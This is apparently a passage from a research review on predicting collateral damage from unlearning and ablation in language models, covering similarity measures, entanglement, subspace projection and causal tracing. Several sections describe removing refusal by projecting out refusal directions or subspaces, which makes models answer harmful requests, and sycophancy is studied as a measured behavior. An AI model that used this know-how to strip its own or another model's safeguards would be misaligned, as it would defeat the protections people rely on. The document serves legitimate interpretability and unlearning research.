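PreUnlearn tests how similarity affects the damage from unlearning, using sets of passages instead of single facts. Su and colleagues sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and built ten forget sets for each subject, making 100 sets of 50 passages. They made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B forget each set separately using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL (which trains a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions). They then measured the damage at three distances from the forget set, which they call layers, unrelated to the model's own layers. L1 is the forget set itself, L2 is other text on the same subject, and L3 is text on the other nine subjects.

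For Llama after gradient ascent, these were the average results:

| Distance | Perplexity ratio | Drop in accuracy on a separate question test |
|---|---|---|
| L1: forget set | 5.20 | 9.3 points |
| L2: same subject | 3.80 | 3.6 points |
| L3: other subjects | 2.42 | 2.9 points |

Average perplexity rose most on the forget set and least on other subjects for every combination of model and method. Perplexity on other subjects still more than doubled in this case, so distance from the forget set reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. Su and colleagues ran the question test only for this case, and accuracy fell almost as much on other subjects as on the same subject.

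The unlearning method had a much larger effect than the distance. Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set almost thirteenfold, while NPO and UNDIAL raised it by at most 65% in either model. A developer may be able to use similarity to predict where damage will occur, but can't estimate its size without knowing the method.

Su and colleagues then trained regressions to predict ρ from 80 features of the forget set, the kept text and the relationship between them. They trained a separate predictor for each model and method, using 90 forget sets on nine subjects. In one test they left out each of the nine subjects in turn, and in the other they used the tenth subject, which the predictor had never seen. They tried three kinds of regression, and the table shows the lowest and highest R²:

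| Model | Unlearning method | R², nine subjects in turn | R², tenth subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient ascent | 0.75–0.82 | 0.57–0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NPO | 0.55–0.82 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UNDIAL | 0.76–0.85 | 0.61–0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gradient ascent | 0.79–0.87 | 0.26–0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 0.34–0.53 | 0.39–0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | UNDIAL | 0.62–0.83 | 0.86–0.89 |

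Even the lowest score is well above 0, so the predictors learned something that carries over to new subjects. The highest scores overstate how well a developer could predict the damage, though, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which regression would do best. For Qwen after gradient ascent, the regression that did best on the nine subjects scored 0.50 on the tenth, and the one that did worst scored 0.75. A single new subject is also weak evidence. Su and colleagues split the data by forget set, so the same kept text may appear in both training and testing, and a predictor could partly learn which texts are fragile.

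They did not test whether a predictor trained on one model or method works on another. A developer with a new model would therefore have to run dozens of unlearning experiments before predicting the outcome of the next one, which makes sense only if they expect many removal requests.

The strongest feature was the distance between centroids. A small separate language model turns each passage into a vector of 384 numbers, and the centroid of a set is the average of its vectors. The closer the centroids of the forget set and the kept text, the more damage the kept text suffered. To see how much this distance could do alone, Su and colleagues compared it with the full set of features on Llama, again leaving out one subject at a time. These are the Spearman correlations between predicted and actual ρ:

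| Unlearning method | Centroid distance and similarity only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Simple distance matches the correlation achieved with all 80 features for UNDIAL and reaches most of it for gradient ascent and NPO. But the paper's figure on ranking gives different values for what appears to be the same test. For UNDIAL, the figure shows correlations of 0.86–0.90 across the two models, compared with 0.59 in the table. For gradient ascent, it shows 0.93, compared with 0.54, although the 0.93 may be for Qwen. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The table's comparison of simple distance with all 80 features is probably still informative, because both columns come from the same procedure, but it is unclear whether these predictors rank removals moderately well or very well.

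PreUnlearn measures distances between texts using a separate model's representations, so the distances are identical for Llama and Qwen. Two other papers find the same pattern using distances inside the model that is unlearning. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that a model's answers changed more on kept examples closer to the forget set, and uses those distances to decide which examples to rehearse most during unlearning. In *GONE* (2026), answer probabilities after unlearning differed by a modest 10% between the quarter of kept facts most similar to the target and the quarter least similar.

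### When similarity predicts almost nothing

The best evidence against similarity comes from ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns something new and forgets other things by accident. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned separate copies of OLMo-1B, an open model, on 85 tasks. They then measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 documents of the kind the model had originally trained on. Forgetting had almost no correlation with how similar a document was to the new task:

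| Measure of similarity | Pearson correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.05 |
| The model's representations of the texts | 0.02 |
| Dot product of the two gradients | 0.06 |
| Dot product of the document's gradient and the actual change in weights | 0.00 |

The last row uses the first-order formula g_k · Δ with the true Δ, which a developer could know only after fine-tuning. Even with the true Δ, the formula failed to predict which documents the model would forget. Jin and Ren compressed the gradients to save memory, which may have added some noise, but the result suggests that the first-order argument can fail completely on a real change.

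A simple formula nevertheless accounted for more than half of the variation in forgetting (R² above 0.5). It multiplies one number for how disruptive each task is by another for how fragile each document is. The model forgets some documents more than others whatever it learns, and this matters more than how well the document matches the task. Newer models had more complicated patterns, so this may become less true over time.

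Jin and Ren used these patterns to predict forgetting on new tasks. Compared with a predictor trained on text similarity, their best general method reduced error by between almost nothing and about a third. However, it requires measuring how much the model forgot on 30 sample documents after at least some training on the new task, so it doesn't strictly predict forgetting in advance. As with gene perturbations, a simple additive baseline was hard to beat on the OLMo models, where adding a task effect to a document effect did nearly as well.

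These results may be compatible with PreUnlearn and CLaRE. Fine-tuning on summarization, for example, isn't very similar to most web pages, so nearly all of Jin and Ren's pairs may be distant ones. PreUnlearn includes kept text on the same subject as the forget set, and Baser and colleagues deliberately included pairs with large effects. Similarity may be good at separating the target's close neighbors from everything else but poor at ranking the distant ones. If so, a developer could use it to decide which neighboring facts to protect and test, but not to conclude that a distant ability is safe.

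### Why refusal is different

Text similarity works for knowledge because a body of knowledge has a subject. Passages about football, for example, share names, events and vocabulary, and the model probably uses some of the same weights to predict them. Their centroid is a reasonable summary of what the developer wants to remove.

The harmful requests a model refuses may be about weapons, fraud or self-harm, so their centroid averages unrelated subjects and may not resemble any of the requests. They are alike in how the model responds to them. A harmless question about chemistry may be close to a request for a bomb recipe in wording and subject, even though the model answers one and refuses the other. Removing refusal could also affect how the model handles requests on any subject, however far their text is from the original examples. Su and colleagues did not test refusal, or methods that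 work directly on a model's representations.

Even for knowledge, similarity in syntax can matter as well as similarity in subject. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work in which unlearning did the most damage to questions with syntax similar to that of the forgotten ones. Forgetting the answer to "When was Benedetto Varchi born?", about a Renaissance historian, can affect the answer to "When was Donald Trump born?", though a measure based on subject would treat the two questions as distant. Refusal may be a more extreme case, where the form of the response matters more than anything in the question.

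Prompts on unrelated subjects can have similar gradients, because the gradient depends on the response as well as the prompt. Training on one prompt can then change the model's response to the other. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the first-order argument to models that refuse too many harmless requests. It estimates how training on one prompt changes the probabilities for the first token of the response to another, which often show whether the model is about to refuse. But the paper aims to reduce unnecessary refusals, so it doesn't show whether gradient similarity could predict which other abilities would suffer if a developer removed refusal altogether.

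## Entanglement: shared structure inside the model

Similarity scores compare one thing to remove with one thing to keep. Many interpretability researchers suspect that collateral damage has a more general cause, which they call entanglement. A model is entangled when it reuses the same internal structure for different behaviors. The shared structure may be directions in the activations, components or weights. Entanglement could explain why removing refusal might affect requests on unrelated subjects. It is easiest to analyze when a developer projects out a single direction, because a short calculation then gives the damage.

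### What projecting out a direction changes

Suppose that a later part of the model uses the activation vector h only through the number w · h, where w is a fixed vector called a linear readout. In the last layer, for example, each possible next token has its own w, and w · h is essentially that token's logit. Projecting out a direction r of length 1 leaves h − (r · h)r, so the output becomes

w · h − (r · h)(w · r).

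The change is the product of r · h, which measures how active the direction is on this input, and w · r, which measures how strongly the readout depends on the direction. If either is zero, the projection does no damage.

If the removed direction is r = (1, 0) and the activation is h = (5, 2), projecting out r leaves (0, 2). The readout w = (0.1, 3) then falls from 6.5 to 6, a loss of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The readout w = (3, 0.1) falls from 15.2 to 0.2, a loss of 5 × 3 = 15. On an input where h = (0, 2), the activation has no component along r, so neither readout changes.

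Over many inputs, the average squared change is (w · r)² times the average of (r · h)². A developer can measure both factors in the intact model. The angle between r and w is not enough to predict the change, because it doesn't measure how active the direction r is on the inputs that matter.

The formula also shows when mean ablation does less damage than zero ablation. Replacing r · h with its average changes the output by (average − r · h)(w · r). If r · h is the same on every input, this change is zero, even if setting r · h to zero would do a lot of harm.

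The calculation is exact only for a linear readout applied directly to the changed vector. A language model's later layers are mostly nonlinear, so a change at one layer can grow or disappear before it reaches the output.

### Overlap between behaviors

A behavior may depend on several directions, which together span a subspace. Two directions span a plane, for example. Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors that are perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The overlap is the mean of the squared cosines of these angles. For two planes with principal angles of 30 and 80 degrees, it is

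(cos² 30° + cos² 80°) ÷ 2 ≈ (0.75 + 0.03) ÷ 2 = 0.39.

Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1, and perpendicular ones have an overlap of 0.

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tested whether this overlap predicts side effects in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They divided refusal into five categories and collected 100 requests for each. Each model received every request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. The difference between the two activations gives one vector per request, and the two main directions in which a category's vectors vary span that category's subspace.

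All five subspaces encode the model's decision to refuse or comply, which makes them look more alike than they are. Before measuring overlap, Sharma and colleagues therefore removed the two directions that correlate most strongly with the decision. They then projected out one category's whole subspace, including the decision directions, at a single layer and tested the model on requests from every category. They measured the decision margin, which is the log probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY".

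These are the changes in the margin for Gemma-2-9B, at the eighth layer from the output. Negative numbers mean less refusal.

| Subspace projected out | Harmful requests | Copyright | Deception | Sexual content | Against policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
| Deception | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
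| Sexual content | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Against policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |

The effects are strongly asymmetric. Projecting out the "against policy" subspace lowers the margin on harmful requests by 6.71, which cuts the odds of refusing about 800-fold. Projecting out the "harmful" subspace lowers the margin on policy requests by only 0.21, which cuts the odds by about a fifth. Overlap between the subspaces can't explain this difference, because overlap is symmetric.

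How far refusal shifts also depends mainly on which subspace the researchers projected out, and hardly at all on which category they tested. Projecting out the "harmful" subspace has little effect even on harmful requests, so that subspace may be a poor description of how the model refuses them. Jin and Ren found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where some tasks cause more forgetting than others regardless of the document.

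Overlap predicted the size of the effects on other categories to some extent. Across the last 12 layers, the Spearman correlation between overlap and effect size was 0.46 in Llama-3-8B, 0.31 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B. Among the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had positive Pearson correlations of about 0.35 and 0.21, but Mistral-Small-24B had a different pattern. The correlations also depend on how many decision directions the researchers remove first. In Llama-3-8B, the Pearson correlation was 0.54 after they removed one, 0.43 after two and 0.02 after four. They chose two partly because it gave a strong correlation, so the reported figures may somewhat overstate the relationship.

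### Decision coupling

To explain the asymmetry, Sharma and colleagues added a second measure, decision coupling, which is how closely a behavior's subspace aligns with the decision directions. A smaller angle between the two means stronger coupling. The decision directions approximate w in the formula above, the readout that matters for refusing, so projecting out a subspace close to them should change the decision a lot, whatever the request is about.

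The two measures predicted effects better together than separately. Strong effects occurred mostly when the two categories overlapped and the one projected out was closely coupled to the decision. In the Gemma and Llama models, overlap helped predict the effect for closely coupled categories but was little help for the others. In the Mistral models, overlap was only weakly related to the effect, even for closely coupled categories. The researchers showed this by sorting pairs of categories into groups, which is a weaker test than predicting effects on behaviors or models left out of the analysis.

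Some individual angles are clear exceptions to the paper's main claim that smaller angles go with stronger effects. In Gemma-2-9B, the smaller of the two principal angles with the decision subspace is 49 degrees for "against policy" and 75 degrees for deception, but projecting out either one has about the same effect. In Mistral-7B, deception has the smallest angle, 35 degrees, but projecting it out changes the margin by only about 0.5, while projecting out sexual content, at 56 degrees, changes it by about 17. In one of the paper's own analyses, wider angles go with stronger effects in several cases for the larger models.

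Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. In Gemma-2-9B, the subspaces for science and math had an overlap of 0.84, but projecting out science changed the margin on math by only 0.25. The subspace for opinion questions overlapped less with the factual subjects (0.24–0.48), yet projecting it out lowered the margin on each by more than 7. Opinion was the most closely coupled to the decision, as the theory predicts, but geography was almost as closely coupled and projecting it out had much smaller effects.

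In the three smaller models, projecting out a random plane had an effect 147 to 319 times smaller than projecting out a category's own subspace, so the effect on refusal depends on which directions are removed. But a random plane is an easy baseline to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to both the activations and the readout, which makes both factors in the formula small. A harder test would use directions that are very active on these prompts but unrelated to refusal.

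Projecting out a subspace was also hardly selective. In Llama-3-8B, the average effect was 4.06 on the target category and 3.71 on the others. Weakening the projection reduced both effects without making it more selective. In Gemma-2-9B, using three directions per category instead of two left the effect on the target category almost unchanged (4.2 compared with 4.3) but raised the effect on the others from 3.8 to 5.1.

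None of these experiments tested general ability. Every outcome was the model's choice between two fixed answers, and the side effects were on other kinds of refusal or sycophancy. The five categories of refusal may largely measure the same function, as the related defects did in the worm embryos. These results therefore don't show whether removing refusal would harm math or coding. Decision coupling might even suggest that math would be unharmed, since a direction that affects only the choice to refuse could change many kinds of refusal without affecting math.

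### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Two behaviors can affect each other even when their directions are perpendicular. Projecting out one direction leaves activity along the other unchanged at that layer, but can change it in later layers. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They started from the usual refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, and used gradient descent to find a second direction that also controls refusal and is exactly perpendicular to the first. When they projected out either direction, the other became weaker in later layers, because those layers mix the two nonlinearly.

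They proposed a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet it if projecting out either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They searched for refusal directions that nearly met this standard and found several in each model. Projecting out any one of them led the model to answer more harmful requests than projecting out a random direction, although directions found later in the search worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, projecting out four or more together worked better than projecting out the usual refusal direction. Refusal in these models therefore seems to involve several partly separate mechanisms.

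A developer can test for representational independence with trial ablations before permanently changing a model, so it could be used as a predictor. Unlike subspace overlap, it takes account of the model's nonlinear layers. However, Wollschläger and colleagues compared refusal directions only with each other. Their results don't establish whether a refusal direction that is independent of, say, a direction used in arithmetic can be removed without harming arithmetic.

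They did measure one effect on a broader benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Projecting out the usual refusal direction lowered seven models' scores by an average of 5.6 points. Projecting out a direction trained to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged lowered them by 3.1 points and removed refusal about as well. The damage therefore depends on both the behavior and the direction a developer chooses, so a measure of entanglement based on one direction can overstate the unavoidable damage.

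### Testing whether entanglement causes damage

A correlation between overlap and damage does not establish whether entanglement causes the damage. An experimenter can try to test this by changing the data, the unlearning method or the model while keeping the other two fixed.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, changed the data. They used image classifiers and measured entanglement from the activations just before the last layer. Their entanglement score is

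(variance of the retain set + variance of the forget set) ÷ average squared distance of the two sets' means from the overall mean.

Suppose each activation is one number and the two sets are the same size, each with a variance of 1. If their means are 0 and 2, the overall mean is 1 and the score is 2 ÷ 1 = 2. If the means are 0 and 10, the overall mean is 5 and the score falls to 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08. A high score means the sets are spread out relative to the gap between them. The score depends only on averages and spread, so two sets can be far apart and still share most of their directions.

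Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores, which averaged about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Every unlearning method did worse on highly entangled sets than on less entangled ones. Methods that train on wrong labels for the forget set did especially badly, probably because they also changed the labels the model gave to similar images in the retain set. Their measure of success combines forgetting with performance on the retain set, so it doesn't measure collateral damage alone.

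To vary the score, the researchers chose images at different distances from the center of the data. Images far from the center may be unusual ones that the model has memorized, and the researchers found that memorization also affects how hard unlearning is. Changing the data therefore can't isolate the effect of entanglement, and a better experiment would change the model.

### Controlling where a model learns

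Changing entanglement in a model requires control over training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a method for this. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. With gradient routing, the developer reduces or blocks some gradients so that chosen texts change only chosen parts of the network. In one version, the developer adds extra neurons, trains the model so that the unwanted material mostly changes those neurons, and then deletes them.

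Routing a small amount of data can also affect how the model handles related data. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" had also become associated with that number. Because of this effect, which they call absorption, a developer may not need to label every relevant text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to a small subnetwork. In each layer, the biology subnetwork consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. The method handles three groups of text differently:

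- For biology articles, the model calculates gradients as usual, but the developer sets the gradients for all weights outside the biology subnetwork to zero. Only the subnetwork learns from these articles.
- For a small sample of other articles, the developer switches off the subnetwork while the model makes its predictions. The rest of the model learns to manage without it.
- For the remaining articles, training is normal.

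After training, the developer deletes the subnetwork. The model then had a better trade-off between forgetting biology and retaining other knowledge than models trained on Wikipedia without the biology articles, presumably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. Training took 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. The removal was also hard to reverse. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost, compared with 13 million after RMU, a method that unlearns by further training. In a separate experiment with models of 8 to 64 million parameters, Shilov and colleagues found that less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as models got larger. All of these models are tiny by current standards.

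### The controlled experiment

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six versions of the same 254-million-parameter model on the same Wikipedia text, with SGTM active for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They then made every version unlearn biology with ordinary methods that used no information about how the model was trained, rather than by deleting the biology subnetwork.

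First they checked that SGTM had changed entanglement. By all three measures, including Zhao and colleagues' score, biology became more separate from other subjects as the share of SGTM training grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fall into two clusters. As a control, they compared ordinary articles with articles on subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry. These two groups also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

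They then compared how much the loss on the retain set rose once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

| Unlearning method | How it works | Retain cost, most entangled model ÷ most disentangled models |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | Raises the loss on biology, especially on words the model predicts confidently, and trains on the retain set | About 4 |
| WDR | Trains on the retain set while pushing all the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 |
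| RMU | Pushes one layer's activations in random directions on biology and holds them steady on the retain set | About 4 |

The evidence is clearest for WGA, where the most entangled model had the most damage to unrelated capabilities at every level of forgetting. With WDR, the differences between models were small, and the error bars overlapped. Entanglement may matter less there because WDR never trains on the biology articles, so its changes are less specific to biology. With RMU, the damage was about a hundredth of that with WDR, and the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the most disentangled ones. A fourfold reduction in such slight damage may not matter much in practice.

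Wybitul and colleagues also measured damage to medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which none of the methods trained the model to protect. The most entangled model again lost about four times as much under WGA. The models ranked in the same order under WDR, though their error bars overlapped, and in no clear order under RMU.

This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, because the text and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. However, SGTM changes more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. The most obvious alternative explanation is that it concentrates biology knowledge in a few neurons and heads, which may make unlearning easier even if the representations overlap just as much. Another is that SGTM directly trains the rest of the model to work when the biology subnetwork is off. An experiment that changed entanglement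 without concentrating the knowledge would help separate these explanations.

A developer typically has one model and wants to know which removals would do the most damage. The experiment instead compares different models that unlearn the same subject, and most of the differences are between two clusters. Entanglement could cause damage and still be too crude a measure to rank removals within one model.

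Entanglement may also affect how well a removal works. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how connected different pieces of knowledge are in four models before they unlearned facts about Harry Potter or US senators. The measure helped predict which prompts would still reveal the facts. But the correlation between entanglement and the models' answers had opposite signs for a method that mostly suppresses knowledge and one that disrupts representations more deeply. As with collateral damage, the measure can have different implications for different methods.

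### How much damage is unavoidable?

If entanglement causes damage, some removals may be impossible to do cleanly. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, calculated the minimum for a simple case, in which a developer wants an image or speech classifier to forget several classes. The last layer of such a classifier has one linear readout per class, so the projection formula applies exactly. The developer must project out enough directions that a newly trained linear classifier can't tell the forgotten classes apart. Under simplifying assumptions, the smallest possible total squared change in the retained classes' outputs is

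sum of cos² θ × s over all the principal angles θ,

where the angles are between the directions that distinguish the forgotten classes and the subspace that the retained readouts use. For each angle, s is the total squared strength of those readouts along the matching direction. With angles of 30 and 80 degrees and strengths of 4 and 10, the minimum is about 0.75 × 4 + 0.03 × 10 = 3.3.

This is the earlier formula summed over several directions and readouts. The activity term is missing because the simplest version assumes all directions are equally active on the retained classes, an assumption that a more general version drops. Weighting each angle by s also corrects a weakness of plain overlap, which treats a shared direction as equally important however much the readouts depend on it.

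On five datasets of objects, faces and voices, the predictions matched the measured changes with an R² of 0.93 to 1.00. This is much better than any predictor for language models, but the task is also much easier because the formula describes almost exactly what was measured. More usefully, the formula also tracked the loss of accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92 where entanglement was strongest. Removing random subspaces of the same size did much less damage, so the damage depends on which directions the projection removes, not just how many.

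The minimum applies only if the developer applies the same change to every input. Cai and colleagues avoided it with a gate that applies the projection mainly when the classifier's scores suggest that the input belongs to a forgotten class. In one test, a speech classifier had to forget ten speakers. A newly trained linear classifier recognized 80.9% of the test recordings from retained speakers with the fixed projection and 92.4% with the gate. In both cases it recognized none from the forgotten speakers. So damage isn't inevitable even when the subspaces overlap heavily, provided the model's scores can identify the inputs that the removal should affect.

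In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) studied whether the activations for two concepts in image generators fall in the same region, a kind of entanglement that a gate can't easily avoid. Concepts can use the same directions without falling in the same region. Two speakers' voices, for example, may use the same directions with different values, which lets a gate tell them apart. But if prompts for horses and donkeys produce nearly the same activations, a gate at that layer can't separate them.

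Their entanglement coefficient, κ, is the share of the target's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. To estimate it, they counted how many of the target's activations lie close to an activation for a related concept. They then derived a lower bound on the damage:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) ÷ L.

Here γ is how far the activations for other concepts move on average, ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target, and L is how quickly that probability can change as the activations move. For the same degree of erasure, doubling κ doubles the minimum damage. The proof assumes that the overlap contains at least a fraction κ of the prompts for other concepts. This doesn't follow from the definition, because an overlap can cover most of the target's region and still contain few of the prompts for other concepts.

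The predictions held up fairly well on the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. With STEREO, an aggressive erasure method, these were the results:

| Concept erased | Estimated κ | Images of related concepts still recognizable, relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% |

Part of this pattern comes from the choice of related concepts, which include puppies and labradors for "dog" and mares and foals for "horse". A model that can no longer draw dogs should also fail to draw a labrador, so much of this "damage" is successful erasure. The same choice raises κ, since activations for labradors lie close to activations for dogs. For horses, mares alone account for 0.78 of the estimated κ of 0.81. The castle result is more worrying, because a fortress or a palace isn't necessarily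 a castle, and the method still ruined about two-thirds of those images despite a low κ.

The trend was much flatter when Wang and colleagues tested four methods on five more concepts, including snakes, trees and cars. As κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the average share of related images preserved fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%. The choice of method made a far larger difference. Across thirteen methods, the average share preserved on the original five concepts ranged from 18.0% to 88.6%, and the methods that preserved the most usually removed less of the target. No method both removed over 90% of the target and preserved over 80% of related images.

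## Causal importance: what tracing and ablation tests predict

Overlap between two subspaces shows what two behaviors share, but not how much either behavior depends on the shared part. A causal predictor measures that dependence more directly, by recording what happens to the model's answers when a researcher changes or switches off one part of the model.

Researchers use tracing and ablation tests to find where a model computes a behavior. Changing the model there causes collateral damage to the extent that its other abilities rely on the same place, so it may not be the best place to change the behavior, though researchers often assume it is. Similarly, a kitchen light depends on the house's main fuse, but so does everything else electrical in the house, so unscrewing the bulb is a better way to turn off the light than removing the fuse.

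### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing is the test that Meng and colleagues used to choose a layer for ROME. It runs the model on the same prompt three times. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. The model reads the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves all the activations.
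2. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but restores the saved activations at one token, in a few neighboring layers. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, those activations carried information about the fact.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

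(probability after restoring − noisy probability) ÷ (normal probability − noisy probability).

Repeating the third run, which restores some of the activations, for every token and layer gives a map of where the information is. For MLP layers, the effects are largest on average at the last token of the subject, in the early and middle layers. Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME to edit there, and its default in GPT-J is layer 6.

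### Tracing and the choice of layer

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J reproduces correctly, they measured the tracing effect at nine of the model's 28 layers and made a separate ROME edit at each of those layers. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero.

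In regressions predicting each edit's success, the choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, the tracing effect alone gave 0.016, and the two together gave 0.948. This is a somewhat weak test of tracing, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But tracing also added very little to predictions for other editing methods, whose success varied more.

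One version of the experiment is closer to removal because the edit only had to make the true answer less probable. In that version, tracing added at most 0.003 to R² for any of the four editing methods. The largest gain from tracing was 0.032, in an artificial version where the edit had to work on the same noisy prompts that tracing uses. Setting activations to zero predicted which edits would succeed no better than restoring them did.

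Here, the neighborhood score measures collateral damage by how much an edit changes the probability of the new, false answer for similar subjects. Tracing did little to predict this score, adding 0.02 or less to R² in every case. Layer choice also predicted it poorly, with an R² of only 0.011 for ROME edits that inserted a new fact, although it predicted the success of the same edits almost perfectly. The score tracks only the false answer, even in the experiments on erasing facts, so it could miss a neighbor whose true answer became less probable.

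The best layer to edit also depends on which damage a developer wants to avoid. Editing later layers was generally better for preserving the model's descriptions of the edited subject, but the other scores were mostly better when earlier layers were edited.

Tracing may fail to identify the best layer to edit because every layer adds to the same residual stream. An edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, so it can change a fact even where the model doesn't normally store it. Hase and colleagues still defend tracing as a way to learn how models recall facts. It pointed researchers to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. It was less helpful for choosing between attention and MLP layers, because both can show large tracing effects. Researchers needed editing experiments to find that MLP layers are the better target.

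### Does unlearning need the right weights?

Location could matter more for unlearning by further training than for a single edit. Several methods try to locate the weights that store the unwanted knowledge, then train only those to avoid damaging everything else. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of choosing the weights on two models that had learned facts about invented authors. Each method chose 10% of the value vectors, which an MLP layer combines to produce its output. Training a random 10% gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than any of the three.

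To rule out the possibility that the methods had chosen the wrong weights, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the model would store the facts. They trained it on the retain set using all its weights, and then on the forget set while updating only a random 10% of the value vectors. They then made it unlearn the forget set by training either those same vectors or a different random 10%. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, scored by the area under the retain-forget trade-off curve (higher is better).

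| Unlearning method | Vectors that learned the facts | Other random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 |
| DPO (direct preference optimization) | 0.492 | 0.497 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 |

None of the differences was significant in either model. With only five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but probably not a large one. The model can apparently unlearn a fact through changes to weights that weren't involved in learning it.

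A newer experiment is more favorable to localization. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, took most of the model's weights, and stored each group's details in a separate 5% of them. They could then measure how precisely an unlearning method targets the right weights, using an AUC where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO was the most precise of three existing methods but scored only 0.515.

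Boglioni and colleagues then tested a simple method that changed only the weights known to hold the forget set, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. It removed about as much of the forget set as SimNPO and did less damage to general performance. After another round of fine-tuning, it also leaked fewer of the deleted email addresses, although the two methods did equally well on phone and driver's license numbers.

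The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Boglioni and colleagues mainly compared their method with other methods, whereas Lee and colleagues used the same method throughout and changed only the location. Some of the advantage Boglioni and colleagues found may therefore come from their method, or from changing fewer weights. The experiments also differ in what else the target weights stored. In Boglioni and colleagues' experiment, the details to forget and the details to keep were in separate weights, while in Lee and colleagues' experiment every weight had already learned from the retain set. Knowing where a behavior is stored may reduce collateral damage mainly when little else is stored there.

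Other work supports choosing where to edit a model based on what its components do. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) targeted the components that look up facts about a subject. In tests on sports facts and CounterFact, this had fewer side effects than other approaches and made it harder to retrain the model on the deleted facts. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. Ablating these vectors removed the knowledge, while common unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and mostly stopped the model from using them. Localization can therefore help a developer choose which kind of component to target, or check whether a removal is more than superficial, even if it doesn't predict the damage.

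### Estimating an ablation from gradients

To forecast damage, a developer can apply a causal test to the abilities that should survive. The cheapest version doesn't switch anything off. It reuses the first-order formula behind GradSim. Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, so if its slope on some kept text is g, the loss on that text changes by about

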